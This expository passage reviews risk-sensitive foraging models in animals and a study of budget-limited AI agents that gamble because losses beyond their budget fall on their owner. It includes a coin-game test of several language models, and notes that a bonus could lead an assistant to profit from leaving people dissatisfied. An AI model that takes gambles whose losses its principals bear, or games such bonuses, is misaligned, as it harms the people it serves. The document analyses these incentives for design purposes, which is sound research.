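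An animal that needs some food to survive and more to breed may do best with moderate variability, as in Houston and Rosenström's example. The same can happen in Andrew Hurly's model, where payoffs follow a bell curve. With the same thresholds as before (1 unit to survive and 3 to breed, equally valued), an animal that expects to have 2.5 units scores 0.5 if there is no variability. With a standard deviation of 1, its score rises to about 0.62, because it has a 31% chance of breeding and a 93% chance of survival. With a standard deviation of 4, the score falls to about 0.55, because the animal often fails to survive. Hurly used the model to explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred an option of intermediate variance.

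### Starving or being eaten

Finding food can be dangerous. Juvenile bluegill sunfish avoid largemouth bass by moving from open water to shallows where they find less food. *The Many Faces of Fear* (Preisser and Bolnick, 2008) describes an experiment in which researchers glued spiders' mouthparts shut so they could not bite. Grasshoppers still switched to less nutritious plants in the spiders' presence, and more of them died as a result. Preisser and Bolnick explain that accepting a greater chance of starvation can be worthwhile if the increase is smaller than the resulting drop in the chance of being caught.

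A common rule is that an animal should feed where the ratio of mortality to food intake is lowest. This rule doesn't depend on the animal's energy reserves, so it is the same for a starving fish and a well-fed one. But food is usually worth more to a starving animal, which also has less to lose by dying.

The earlier foraging table can be used to measure this. Suppose a bird can get one extra seed by exposing itself to a predator that will kill it with probability d. Its chance of surviving the night is V(x) if it stays hidden and (1 − d)V(x + 1) if it goes for the seed. It should go if

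d < 1 − V(x)/V(x + 1).

The greatest danger worth accepting for one seed is then as follows.

| Reserve | With seven choices left | With three choices left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 64% |
| 2 | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 12% | 31% |

The hungrier bird should accept more danger in both columns. Yet all three birds should feed at the steady place with seven choices left and at the variable one with three left. So we can't tell from an animal's willingness to face danger whether it should prefer variable food. Dingemanse and Wolf (2010) make the same distinction for the models of boldness they review in *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*. Those models concern only danger.

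The argument also applies to animals that are in no danger of starving. Let A be the number of offspring an animal can still expect to have, and suppose an action would add b more but kill the animal with probability d. The action is worthwhile if (1 − d)(A + b) is greater than A, or equivalently if

A < b(1 − d)/d.

If an action adds 0.1 offspring at a 2% risk of death, an animal that expects fewer than 4.9 future offspring should take it. An animal that expects more should not, because it has more to lose by dying.

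In 1994, Clark called this the asset-protection principle. Reinhardt (2002), in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, summarizes its two predictions. Animals should become less willing to face predators as they build up assets, but should generally accept more danger later in the foraging season. Over a single day, the bird in the table should similarly accept more danger with three choices left than with seven, at every level of reserves, because it has fewer chances to find the food safely.

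### How much to keep in reserve

If both hunger and predators can kill, an animal needs some level of reserves at which to stop looking for food. *The influence of the starvation–predation trade‐off* gives a simple formula for the total death rate:

μ = φS(τ) + ραβ.

The first term represents starvation. Interruptions to feeding occur at rate φ, and S(τ) is the probability that an interruption lasts longer than τ, the time the animal can survive on its reserve. The second term represents predation, where ρ is the share of time spent foraging, α is the rate of attacks while foraging and β is the probability that an attack is fatal. Foraging more builds up the reserve and makes starvation less likely, but it exposes the animal to more attacks.

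*Fatness and fitness* (Higginson, McNamara and Houston, 2016) models an animal that either forages or rests in each period. Foraging yields food 40% of the time and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a predator attack. Resting yields no food but is safe. Extra weight makes the animal easier to catch, so it is three times as likely to be killed with a full reserve as with an empty one. The best policy is to forage when the reserve is 19 units or less and rest when it is higher.

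Aiming for too small a reserve is much worse than aiming for too large a one. An animal that finds food on 40% of its attempts has a 7.8% chance of finding nothing in five attempts, 0.6% in ten and 0.004% in twenty. The danger of starvation therefore drops steeply as the target rises from a low level, then flattens out, while the danger from predators rises slowly throughout. At the best target, a small further increase would raise deaths from predators as much as it would lower deaths from starvation. Because the starvation curve is nearly flat at that point, a little extra reserve adds very little to the animal's overall risk of death. The researchers found the same asymmetry when they added famines to the model.

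When animals keep to the best target for their reserves, far more of them die from predators than from starvation. The risk of starvation still strongly influences their behavior, because if food were certain, they would do best to carry just enough to stay alive. Few animals starve, because they keep a reserve large enough to prevent it, so a low rate of starvation is not evidence that scarcity has little effect on a species' behavior.

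The target also depends on the danger of foraging. When predators are more common, an animal should stop foraging at a lower reserve and accept a greater chance of starvation. If moving between the refuge and the feeding place is dangerous, the animal should have two thresholds, starting to forage when its reserve falls to the lower one and stopping when it reaches the upper one. Between them it should continue what it was doing, so two animals with the same reserve may behave differently even if both follow the best policy.

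### Whether boldness evens out reserves

An animal that becomes bold when hungry will usually find more food and then become cautious again, while a well-fed animal that stays hidden gets hungrier. Dingemanse and Wolf describe this as negative feedback, because differences in reserves lead to behavior that reduces those differences. If this were the only process at work, animals would take turns being bold.

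Some models predict lasting differences instead. In one, two animals are safer or find more food when they forage together. The hungrier one leaves the refuge first and returns last. But the other benefits from its company and goes out to feed too, so the gap in their reserves can last for some time.

Lasting differences between individuals can also arise if good condition makes an animal better at escaping or defending itself. Boldness is then less dangerous for it, and the food it gains by being bold keeps it in good condition. This mechanism, called state-dependent safety, predicts that well-fed animals will be bolder than hungry ones. Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2021), in *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours*, contrast it with asset protection, which predicts the reverse. A model described in *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* predicts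 that state-dependent safety will produce the largest differences between individuals at intermediate combinations of food and predation.

Asset protection can also preserve differences in caution between animals. Dingemanse and Wolf give the example of a parent that faces danger to feed its young. The benefit goes to the offspring, so the parent's own prospects don't improve and it has no reason to become more cautious. Differences also last if each dangerous act adds very little to an animal's prospects, or if taking risks produces offspring now while caution produces them later.

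Evidence for these feedbacks in real animals was fairly weak until recently, according to *State-behaviour feedbacks between boldness and food intake shape escape responses in fish*, a study of sticklebacks. It found that bolder fish may respond better to a predator and recover sooner, but they also tend to eat more, which works against this advantage.

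## The case that any reward-maximizing agent with a budget will shift both ways

Models of foraging animals assume that an animal seeks food to achieve some further aim, such as living until morning or leaving offspring. An artificial agent usually maximizes a reward instead, and its designer may never mention survival. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that an agent that maximizes the plain sum of its rewards can still become cautious or start to gamble as its budget shrinks. Its behavior changes only because it earns nothing once its budget reaches zero and can't lose more than it has.

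### Limited liability and continuation value

At each step the agent adds its reward R, which may be negative, to its budget b. A loss larger than the budget only brings the budget down to zero, so the reward that the agent actually experiences is the clipped reward

max(−b, R).

An agent with 10 units that suffers a loss of 100 loses only 10. The value of having budget b at step t is then

vₜ(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) vₜ₊₁(b′),

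where P(b′) is the probability that the agent's next budget is b′, and the sum runs over positive budgets only. The first term contains the agent's limited liability, since the worst outcomes cost it no more than b. The second is its continuation value, which it forfeits if it runs out. As in the foraging models, backward induction from the last step finds the best action for every budget.

Each clipped reward equals the change in the agent's budget, so the rewards add up to the final budget minus the starting one. The agent therefore aims to maximize its average final budget, counting any debt as zero.

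At the last step, the agent ends with b + R if that is positive and with nothing otherwise. This is a convex function of R, flat at zero for large losses and then rising one for one with R. By Jensen's inequality, a more variable option is worth at least as much as a steadier one with the same mean, and it is worth more if its losses can exceed the budget. At earlier steps, a budget of zero is still worth nothing, but a budget of one may be worth nearly as much as a budget of two, because the agent can carry on with either. The steep drop in value at zero makes the agent cautious at these steps.

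A hungry bird gambles because it needs a certain reserve by dusk and a steady supply won't provide it. The artificial agent, which has no target to reach, gambles because a loss can exceed its budget and it doesn't bear the excess. That reason doesn't apply to the bird in McNamara and Houston's simplest model, where it loses at most one unit per period and so never faces a loss larger than its reserve.

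Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that answers a person's questions. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation if it runs out. A satisfied reply adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one.

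| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average clipped reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer. That answer risks a loss of 100 and the moderate answer risks a loss of 20, but the assistant can lose only the 10 it has, and the loss of 100 is half as likely. With a larger budget, the assistant can lose more of the 100. The two answers are equally good for it at a budget of 50, and above that it gives the moderate one.

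Limited liability can also lead an agent with a smaller budget to expect a larger gain near the end. With a budget of 10, the assistant expects to add 9 in the last round, but with a budget of 50 it expects to add only 7. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that at the last step the expected further reward never rises with the budget, because an agent with a larger budget has more to lose.

### When the agent gambles and when it plays safe

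Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare the agent's choices with three rules. A risk-neutral agent picks the action with the highest average reward, ignoring its budget. An agent with survival preferences, their version of risk aversion, tries to survive either the next step (short term) or until the horizon (long term). A risk-seeking agent picks the action with the highest average gain, counting every loss as zero. For the assistant, the moderate answer is the risk-neutral choice, asking for more detail is the survival choice, and the very detailed answer is the risk-seeking choice, with an average gain of 9.5.

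None of these rules depends on the spread of outcomes. A guaranteed gain of 10 would count as the risk-seeking choice if no other action had a higher average gain. Two rules can also select the same action, which then fits two labels.

According to Lemma 1, for any horizon there is a budget above which the agent is risk-neutral, and this budget falls as the end approaches. The proof uses a budget so large that the agent couldn't lose it all even if the worst outcome occurred in every remaining round, so neither clipping nor ruin can affect the agent. For the assistant with five rounds left, a budget above 500 is certainly enough. The smallest sufficient budget may be much lower, as it is with one round left, when 50 is enough.

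The other results concern low budgets. Theorem 1 applies when one action gives the best chance of surviving the next step at every budget, and at low budgets beats every alternative by at least β. Let ε be the most immediate reward the agent could give up by choosing this action, and let v_max and v_min be the highest and lowest continuation values over the budgets it might have next. The agent takes the safe action if

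β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min)/v_max.

Suppose the safe action gives up at most 5 units and the continuation value lies between 90 and 100. The agent is sure to choose the safe action if it improves the chance of survival by at least 15 percentage points. With a much longer horizon, the continuation value might lie between 990 and 1,000, and 1.5 points would be enough.

That example assumes that the gap between v_max and v_min stays about the same as the horizon grows. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that the gap often grows more slowly than the values, because an agent with a low budget can escape danger in a few steps and then do as well as one with a high budget. But if every action is dangerous at low budgets, some agents will fail before they can escape. If one in five fail, v_min stays about 20% below v_max however long the horizon, and the theorem guarantees caution only if the safe action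 improves survival by more than 20 percentage points. The agent may still play safe for a smaller improvement.

Theorem 2 concerns survival until the horizon. Here β is the safest action's advantage in the chance of lasting that long. The agent takes this action if

β ≥ G/b,

where G is the extra reward that the alternative would bring from the runs in which the agent survives, weighted by their probability. An agent that fails loses its whole budget, so βb is the average amount that the safer action saves, and it has to be at least as large as G. This is close to a restatement of the agent's objective. It doesn't show how often the condition will hold.

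Theorem 3 gives a condition for gambling. It applies when the budget is so small that any loss would end the agent. The agent takes the risk-seeking action if its advantage in average gains is at least

v_max P(the alternative brings a gain) − v_min P(the risk-seeking action brings a gain) + b.

In the last round the agent has no future rounds to lose, so the condition reduces to the advantage being at least b. An agent with almost nothing left will therefore always gamble in that round if one action has a higher average gain than the rest.

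These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they can be far from the budget at which the agent switches. In the last round, the very detailed answer gains 0.5 more on average than the moderate one, so Theorem 3 only guarantees that the assistant prefers it at budgets up to 0.5. Direct calculation shows that the assistant prefers it at any budget below 50.

In one summary of their results, Jarne Ornia and colleagues write that large budgets and long horizons encourage risk aversion, while small budgets and short horizons encourage risk seeking. The claim about large budgets conflicts with Lemma 1, which implies that an agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral. In their closing discussion, they more accurately attribute both shifts to low budgets.

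| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Low budget | gambles | plays safe |
| Very large budget | takes the highest average | takes the highest average |

They found the same pattern when they calculated the best policy for a problem with ten randomly generated actions, each with four possible rewards between −20 and 20. Over very short horizons, an agent with a low budget did better on average than one that always chose the action with the highest average reward and bore every loss. Over longer horizons it did worse, because it gave up reward for safety.

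The pattern requires the agent to have at least one action with a positive average reward, or else it has no future worth protecting. Some losses must also be larger than the budget, or limited liability has no effect. Finally, the agent must know the odds and plan perfectly, and only one resource can run out, assumptions that Jarne Ornia and colleagues list as limitations of their work.

### The coin game

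A game with two coins shows how the horizon changes the choice. The player starts with $1 and must stop if the money runs out. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin pays $10 or costs $10, with equal odds. Silver has the higher average and no risk, so without limited liability the player would have no reason to flip gold.

In the last round, a player with b dollars ends with b + 1 after flipping silver. If b is 10 or less, losing on gold leaves the player with nothing, so a player who flips gold ends with (b + 10)/2 on average. Gold has the higher average whenever the player has less than $8. A player with $1 ends with an average of $5.50 after flipping gold, compared with $2 after flipping silver.

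With two rounds left, the two coins are equally good. A player who flips silver first has $2 and then flips gold in the last round, for an average of $6. A player who flips gold first has an even chance of reaching $11, which silver then raises to $12, so the average is also $6.

With three rounds left, flipping silver first takes the player to $2 and an average final total of $6.50. Flipping gold first takes it to $11 half the time, with two rounds left. If it then flipped silver twice, it would finish with $13, so gold first would also be worth $6.50. Flipping gold again is better. A win takes the player to $21, and a final silver flip brings that to $22. A loss leaves it with $1 and a last gamble worth $5.50. These two outcomes average $13.75, so gold first is worth half of that, $6.875. Gold is the better first choice only because the player will flip gold again after a win.

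| Rounds left | Average final wealth, gold first | Average final wealth, silver first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | $2.00 |
| 2 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 3 | $6.875 | $6.50 |
| 5 | $7.72 | $7.63 |
| 8 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| 9 | $9.50 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $11.00 |

Gold's advantage is large only in the last round. The coins tie with two, four, six, seven or eight rounds left, and silver is better with nine or more. With ten rounds left, a player who flips silver every time is certain to finish with $11. A player who starts with gold goes broke half the time and otherwise finishes with $20.

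A longer horizon can postpone the gamble without removing it. With twelve rounds, the player does best to flip silver ten times, reaching $11 with two rounds left, and then switch to gold. A single loss would no longer ruin the player, but limited liability still affects the choice, because after a loss the player would have only $1 at stake in the final gamble.

### Language models in the coin game

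Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the game to five language models available in 2025. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were not. In the prompt, the researchers described a rational player who wants to maximize expected returns and asked which coin to flip first.

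With ten rounds to play, all five models chose silver. With three rounds and as much time to think as they needed, the reasoning models chose gold and the other two chose silver. When told to answer quickly and intuitively, the reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that a model exploits limited liability only if it reasons well enough to notice it. They describe the test as a qualitative illustration without statistical significance and print one answer from each model to each prompt.

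The printed answers give some support to this explanation. In the three-round game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated the correct values for the two coins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no comparable figures and said it chose gold because a larger bankroll would help in later rounds.

The ten-round game is a weaker test because a model that ignores limited liability will also choose silver. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full $10 loss and valued choosing gold first at $4.50 in further gains, instead of the $9 it is worth when limited liability caps the loss. Silver is worth $10, so the model still reached the right answer. It had capped the loss correctly in the three-round game.

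The wording of the prompt may also explain some of the silver choices. The models were told that they would "need to pay up" if they lost on gold and that play would stop when they ran out of money, but not that any remaining debt would be canceled. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both wrote that a loss would leave the player at −$9. If that debt counts, silver is the better first flip in the three-round game, with an average of $4 against $2 for gold, so their answer may have been correct for the game as they understood it.

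The prompt gave the models their objective, so the test mostly measured whether they could find the best policy. It provides little evidence about how they would behave if they ran short of money while doing some other task.

### When someone else bears the loss

An agent usually acts for an owner, who may have to pay whatever the agent can't. If a trading program loses more than its budget, it stops, but the owner still owes the debt. Jarne Ornia and colleagues model this by giving the owner the full reward R and the agent the clipped reward.

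In the three-round coin game, the agent's best policy raises its wealth by $5.875 on average. If the owner pays every loss in full, the same policy earns the owner only $0.25 on average, while three silver flips would earn $3. In the assistant example, the moderate answer is worth 7 on average to the person and the very detailed one 4.5, but with a budget below 50 and one round left, the assistant chooses the very detailed one.

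A heavier penalty for the worst outcome doesn't discourage gambling by an agent with a small budget, because clipping limits its loss to what it has left. An agent with a budget of 10 loses 10 whether the outcome's reward is −100 or −1,000,000. The heavier penalty can affect richer agents, but not the agents most inclined to gamble, because they have the least left to lose.

Rewarding an alternative to the unwanted action can work because nothing limits how much an agent can gain. Proposition 1 gives a condition that guarantees this when the owner can attach bonuses to outcomes but not directly to actions. If some action shares no outcomes with the unwanted one, a large enough bonus on its outcomes will make the agent choose it. For the assistant, asking for more detail always gets a neutral response, which neither of the other actions can produce. With a budget of 10 and one round left,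 a bonus of more than 8 on neutral responses makes asking for more detail its best choice.

This remedy prevents the worst outcome, but the person gets a request for more detail, worth 1, instead of the moderate answer they wanted, worth 7. A bonus on satisfied responses wouldn't help, because the very detailed answer produces them slightly more often than the moderate one.

Even if the assistant couldn't ask for more detail, a bonus could prevent the very detailed answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that no bonus would be sure to, since both remaining answers can satisfy the person, but the condition in Proposition 1 isn't necessary for a bonus to work. Only the moderate answer can leave the person merely dissatisfied, so the owner could attach a bonus to that outcome. With a budget of 10 and one round left, any bonus above 20 makes the assistant's best choice the moderate answer, which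 is also what the person wants. But the assistant then gains from leaving people dissatisfied, and if it had another way to do so, it might use it.

Lemma 1 suggests that the owner could instead give the agent a bigger budget. With one round left, an assistant with more than 50 units would choose the moderate answer without any bonus. This would remove its reason to gamble, but the owner would have to put more at stake.

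Conflict can also arise when the owner cares about a longer future than the agent plans for. Planning further ahead takes more computation, so a designer may give the agent a short horizon. In a ten-round coin game, an agent that looks only one round ahead starts with gold, because $5.50 is more than $2. If it wins, it flips silver for the rest of the game. It finishes with $20 half the time and nothing the other half, when it could have had $11 for certain.

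Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate how many rounds must be added to the horizon before a safer action becomes the best one. The number is roughly proportional to the agent's total expected reward divided by the safer action's survival advantage. In the assistant example, the agent chooses the very detailed answer at low budgets when the horizon is 100 rounds, but not when it is 200. With the longer horizon, it asks for more detail while satisfaction is low and switches to moderate answers once it has enough satisfaction to survive a bad one.

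### Learning the odds while ruin threatens

The agents discussed so far know the odds. In a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after the slot machine, an agent has to learn them by repeatedly choosing among several options, called arms. Performance is usually measured by regret, which is how much less reward the agent earns than it would by always choosing the arm with the highest average reward. An ordinary bandit algorithm can test poor arms early on because it can make up for the losses in later rounds.

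Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem*, introduced the survival bandit, a version of the bandit problem in which rewards can be negative and the agent must stop if its budget runs out. They asked how to define regret when the agent has to balance reward against the danger of ruin. Perotto, Vakili and colleagues, in *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, later added the expected loss from ruin to the usual measure of regret.

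Clipping doesn't affect an explicit charge for ruin, because the charge doesn't come out of the budget. In the last round of the coin game, with $1 left, gold gives an average of $5.50 and a 50% chance of ruin. A charge of more than $7 for going broke would make silver the better choice. A charge of $9 would match the debt the owner has to pay, so an agent that counted it would value both coins exactly as the owner does.

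Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, use medical trials as their main example. Each arm is a medicine, each round is a patient, and an ethics committee sets the budget, which is the amount of harm at which the trial must stop. The budget is small compared with the number of patients, so a bad start can end the trial before most of them can benefit.

Riou and colleagues prove that no algorithm is best for every set of arms. Suppose an agent has a budget of 1, gains or loses 1 each round, and chooses between an arm that wins 90% of the time and one that wins 60% of the time, without knowing which is which. An algorithm that starts with the left arm survives the first round 90% of the time if the better arm is on the left, but only 60% of the time if it is on the right. For an algorithm that starts with the right arm, these odds are reversed. Because survivors can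 go on earning until the end, the gap between the two algorithms grows in proportion to the length of the game. The researchers therefore look for algorithms that no other algorithm can beat on some sets of arms without doing worse on others.

The arm with the highest average reward may not be the safest. In their main model, each round brings a reward of +1, 0 or −1, with probability p of a gain and q of a loss. If an agent starts with a budget of b and keeps to one arm with p greater than q, its chance of eventual ruin is (q/p)ᵇ. The same formula applies to an animal that can store any amount of food. The safest arm is therefore the one with the highest ratio p/q, while the arm with the highest average reward has the largest difference p − q.

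Suppose one arm gains 20% of the time and loses 5% of the time, averaging 0.15 per round. Another gains 60% of the time and loses 40% of the time, averaging 0.20. An agent that knew these odds and started a very long game with a budget of 5 could expect the following results.

| Strategy | Chance of ruin | Average reward per round, counting ruined runs |
|---|---|---|
| First arm throughout | 0.1% | 0.150 |
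| Second arm throughout | 13.2% | 0.174 |
| First arm until the budget reaches 20, then second | 0.1% | 0.200 |

In this model, the agent should play safe while its budget is small and choose the option with the higher average once its budget is large enough. Continuation value makes it cautious. Limited liability gives it no reason to gamble, because it loses at most one unit at a time from a whole-number budget and so never faces a loss larger than that budget.

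When the agent doesn't know the odds, Riou and colleagues recommend dividing the budget among the arms. The agent may then choose any arm that hasn't used up its share. It is ruined only if every arm uses up its share, so the chance of ruin is the product of each arm's chance of doing so, regardless of the order in which the agent chooses them. No algorithm can lower this chance for some sets of arms without raising it for others.

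Not knowing the odds can make ruin much more likely. Suppose an agent has 10 units and two arms, one that wins 55% of the time and one that wins 45% of the time, and it gains or loses 1 unit each round. If it knew which arm was better, it could use the whole budget on that arm, and its chance of eventual ruin would be about 13%. If it has to split the budget equally, it will eventually lose the 5 units set aside for the worse arm if it keeps choosing that arm, and it has about a 37% chance of losing the 5 units set aside for the better one, so its overall chance of ruin is about 37%.

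Splitting the budget also limits how much the agent can learn. A few early losses may use up the best-paying arm's share, and the agent will then settle for a less profitable arm. Riou and colleagues propose an algorithm that restarts the search whenever the budget passes certain levels, giving every arm a new share of the larger budget. With the two arms above and a first restart at 100 units, these later searches raise the chance of ruin by less than 1 in 20,000. If the levels rise slowly enough with the length of the game, an agent that avoids ruin earns nearly as much per round as if it had chosen the best-paying arm from the start.

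An algorithm that does well in ordinary bandit problems won't necessarily become careful when it can run out of money. *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (Manome, Shinohara and Chung, 2023) reports 10,000 simulated games of up to 50,000 rounds each. The games had 8, 32 or 128 arms and a starting budget of 10 units per arm. One arm won 55% of the time and the others 45%, so an agent that didn't find the best arm early was likely to run out of money.

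They tested Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. It is among the strongest methods for ordinary bandits, but with 128 arms its survival rate was low. By Riou and colleagues' formula, an agent that split the budget equally among the arms would have survived at least 87% of the time, with either 8 or 128 arms. Thompson sampling ignores the remaining budget, so it explores the same way whether the budget is large or nearly gone.

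## The case that risk attitudes come from learning and perception instead

Some biologists think that foraging animals choose among their options without regard to their reserves, as Thompson sampling does. An animal has to learn what each option yields, and on this view, the ordinary ways it learns and remembers amounts make it prefer one option whether or not it is short of food. Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson raised the possibility in 1996. In 2013, Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden argued for it at length, objecting that the budget models implausibly assume that animals know all the odds. Houston and Rosenström write that if Kacelnik and El Mouden are right, it is misguided to explain risk preferences as adaptations to uncertainty.

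The best evidence for this view is that animals respond differently to variable amounts of food and variable delays. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species and found that animals were usually risk-averse when the amount of food varied, but almost always risk-prone when the wait for it varied. Bateson reports both preferences in starlings that peck at lit keys for food. An energy budget might give a bird a reason to avoid variability or to seek it, but it doesn't obviously explain why starlings would avoid it in amounts and seek it in delays.

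### Blurred memories

Weber's law holds that the smallest difference an observer can notice grows in proportion to the size of the things compared. Someone who can barely tell 10 kilograms from 11 needs a difference of 2 kilograms when the lighter weight is 20.

Kacelnik and Fausto Brito e Abreu used this law to formulate scalar utility theory in 1998. *Scalar utility theory and proportional processing* (Rosenström, Wiesner and Houston, 2016) worked out the theory's implications. In the theory, an animal's memory of an amount m is a random draw from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation γm, where γ is constant for a given species and type of reward. The animal has learned how often each outcome occurs. To choose, it recalls one outcome from each option and takes the option with the larger remembered amount or the shorter remembered wait.

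Suppose a starling can choose between four seeds for certain and an even chance of two or six. Suppose also that γ, the ratio of a memory's standard deviation to the amount remembered, is 0.4, a value that Kacelnik and Brito e Abreu estimated for starlings. The bird's memories of two, four and six seeds then have standard deviations of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4.

| Outcome recalled from the variable option | How often | Chance that the fixed option seems larger |
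|---|---|---|
| Two seeds | 50% | 87% |
| Six seeds | 50% | 24% |
| Either | 100% | 56% |

A bird choosing between a fixed option of four seeds and a variable option of two or six remembers six least precisely. It often recalls six as fewer than four, so it chooses the fixed option 56% of the time. Its memory of the variable option has a skewed distribution, with a tall, narrow peak near two and a low, wide one near six. If all the memories were equally precise, the bird would recall two as more than four just as often as it recalled six as fewer than four, and it would have no preference.

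The arithmetic is the same for waits of two, four and six seconds. The fixed wait seems longer 56% of the time, so the bird chooses the variable wait 56% of the time. The same mechanism therefore makes the bird risk-averse for amounts and risk-prone for delays, and the calculation doesn't depend on its hunger. The bird is indifferent between a fixed option and two equally likely outcomes when the fixed option equals the geometric mean of the outcomes, which is the square root of their product. For two and six seeds, that is √12, or about 3.5 seeds, half a seed less than the average.

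*Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2017) applies a similar idea to people, whose choices between lotteries vary randomly from trial to trial. A blurred-memory model predicts this inconsistency, while a model of optimal choice normally predicts that an animal will always pick the better option.

The theory doesn't always predict aversion to variable amounts. Suppose a bird can choose either four seeds for certain or an option that gives five seeds 75% of the time and one seed otherwise. Both options average four seeds, but the variable one usually yields one more. With γ at 0.2, the bird should choose the variable option 59% of the time. With γ at 0.4, it has trouble telling four from five and should be almost indifferent.

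Sharoni Shafir and colleagues found a larger shift of this kind in 2008, when people and honeybees chose between a certain reward of three and an 80% chance of four. A chooser that perfectly recalls one outcome from each option and picks the larger would take the certain reward only 20% of the time, when it recalls getting nothing from the other option. If it couldn't tell three from four, it would also take the certain reward in half of the remaining cases, for a total of 60%. Both species switched from risk-prone to risk-averse when the researchers made the rewards harder to tell apart. Scalar utility theory predicts this switch, but Rosenström and colleagues calculate that under the theory the choosers should become only barely risk-averse, much less so than they did in the experiment.

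Other results are a more serious problem for the theory. It allows only risk aversion or indifference when the variable option has two equally likely amounts that average to the fixed one. Houston and Rosenström list experiments with this design in which pigeons, rats, gorillas, orangutans, capuchins, macaques, people and Siberian jays were risk-prone.

It also predicts more inconsistent choices than pigeons made in an experiment by James Mazur. The pigeons chose between two variable waits, one of which was 4 or 12 seconds. Suppose the other was 6 or 18 seconds. Even with nearly perfect memory, a pigeon would recall 12 seconds from the first option and 6 from the second a quarter of the time, and would then choose the second, although its average wait is longer. Mazur's pigeons rarely chose the option with the longer average wait.

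Rosenström and colleagues propose a direct test that doesn't require an estimate of γ. In the example with four seeds, an experimenter would first offer the bird a choice between four seeds and two, then between four and six. If the bird chose four 87% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second, it should choose four over the even gamble 56% of the time. Any other result would count against the idea that animals recall one outcome at a time.

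### Food divided by time

The contrast between amounts and delays could also come from how an animal calculates its feeding rate. The long-term rate is the average amount of food divided by the average time. The short-term rate is calculated by dividing the amount by the time for each visit, then averaging the results. In the table, a bird either waits for a single seed or spends two seconds reaching a feeding place and one second eating each seed it finds there.

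| Option | Long-term rate (seeds per second) | Short-term rate (seeds per second) |
|---|---|---|
| One seed after 10 seconds | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| One seed after 5 or 15 seconds | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| Four seeds | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Two or six seeds | 0.667 | 0.625 |

A bird that chooses by short-term feeding rate prefers the variable wait because the high rate from getting one seed after five seconds outweighs the low rates from longer waits. It prefers the fixed amount because larger meals take longer to eat, so getting six seeds raises the rate less than getting two lowers it.

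For delays, the short-term rate gives a more exact prediction. The bird should be indifferent when the fixed wait equals the harmonic mean of the two variable waits, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. For waits of 5 and 15 seconds, the harmonic mean is 7.5 seconds.

In 1995, Bateson and Kacelnik gave birds a choice between a fixed wait of 20 seconds and a variable wait that was equally likely to be 2.5 or 60.5 seconds. The birds preferred the variable wait, although it averaged 31.5 seconds. Scalar utility theory and short-term rate theory both predict this preference. But scalar utility theory predicts that birds will be indifferent when the fixed wait is 12.3 seconds, the geometric mean of the two variable waits, while short-term rate theory predicts 4.8 seconds, their harmonic mean. In a later experiment, Bateson and Kacelnik adjusted the fixed wait until starlings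 were indifferent, and the result did not differ significantly from the harmonic mean. This favors short-term rate theory, though Bateson does not report whether the result also ruled out the geometric mean.

The account works less well for amounts. If food takes the same time to eat however much energy it contains, varying the energy shouldn't make a bird risk-averse. Bateson and her colleagues tested this on twelve wild rufous hummingbirds by varying either the volume of nectar in artificial flowers or its sugar concentration. They predicted that the birds would avoid variable volumes and prefer variable concentrations. Instead, the birds were indifferent to variable volumes and avoided variable concentrations. Bateson suggests that differences in concentration may be easier to perceive.

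Hummingbirds have also changed their preferences when researchers added another option. With two types of flower, they preferred constant nectar to slightly variable nectar. When a third type with more variable nectar was also available, the birds preferred the slightly variable type. An animal that gave each flower a fixed value, such as its short-term rate of energy gain, would not do this. Scalar utility theory can't explain it either, because adding an option only adds remembered rewards to compare with those from the slightly variable flower, which can't make the birds more likely to choose it.

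### The sampling effect

Both accounts describe animals that already know their options. But an animal that chooses freely while it learns also decides which options it will learn more about. Many models of learning use the rule

new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward − old estimate),

where η is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The difference in parentheses is the prediction error. With a rate of 1, the learner remembers only the last reward, and with a low rate it averages over many.

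Suppose a learner chooses between a fixed option that always gives a reward of 1 and a variable option that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. It starts with the correct estimate of 1 for each option's average reward and updates its estimates with a learning rate of 0.5. It chooses the option with the higher estimate, or the variable option if the two are tied.

| Step | Choice | Reward | Fixed estimate | Variable estimate |
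|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | variable | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | variable | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 3 | variable | 0 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | fixed | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 5 | fixed | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

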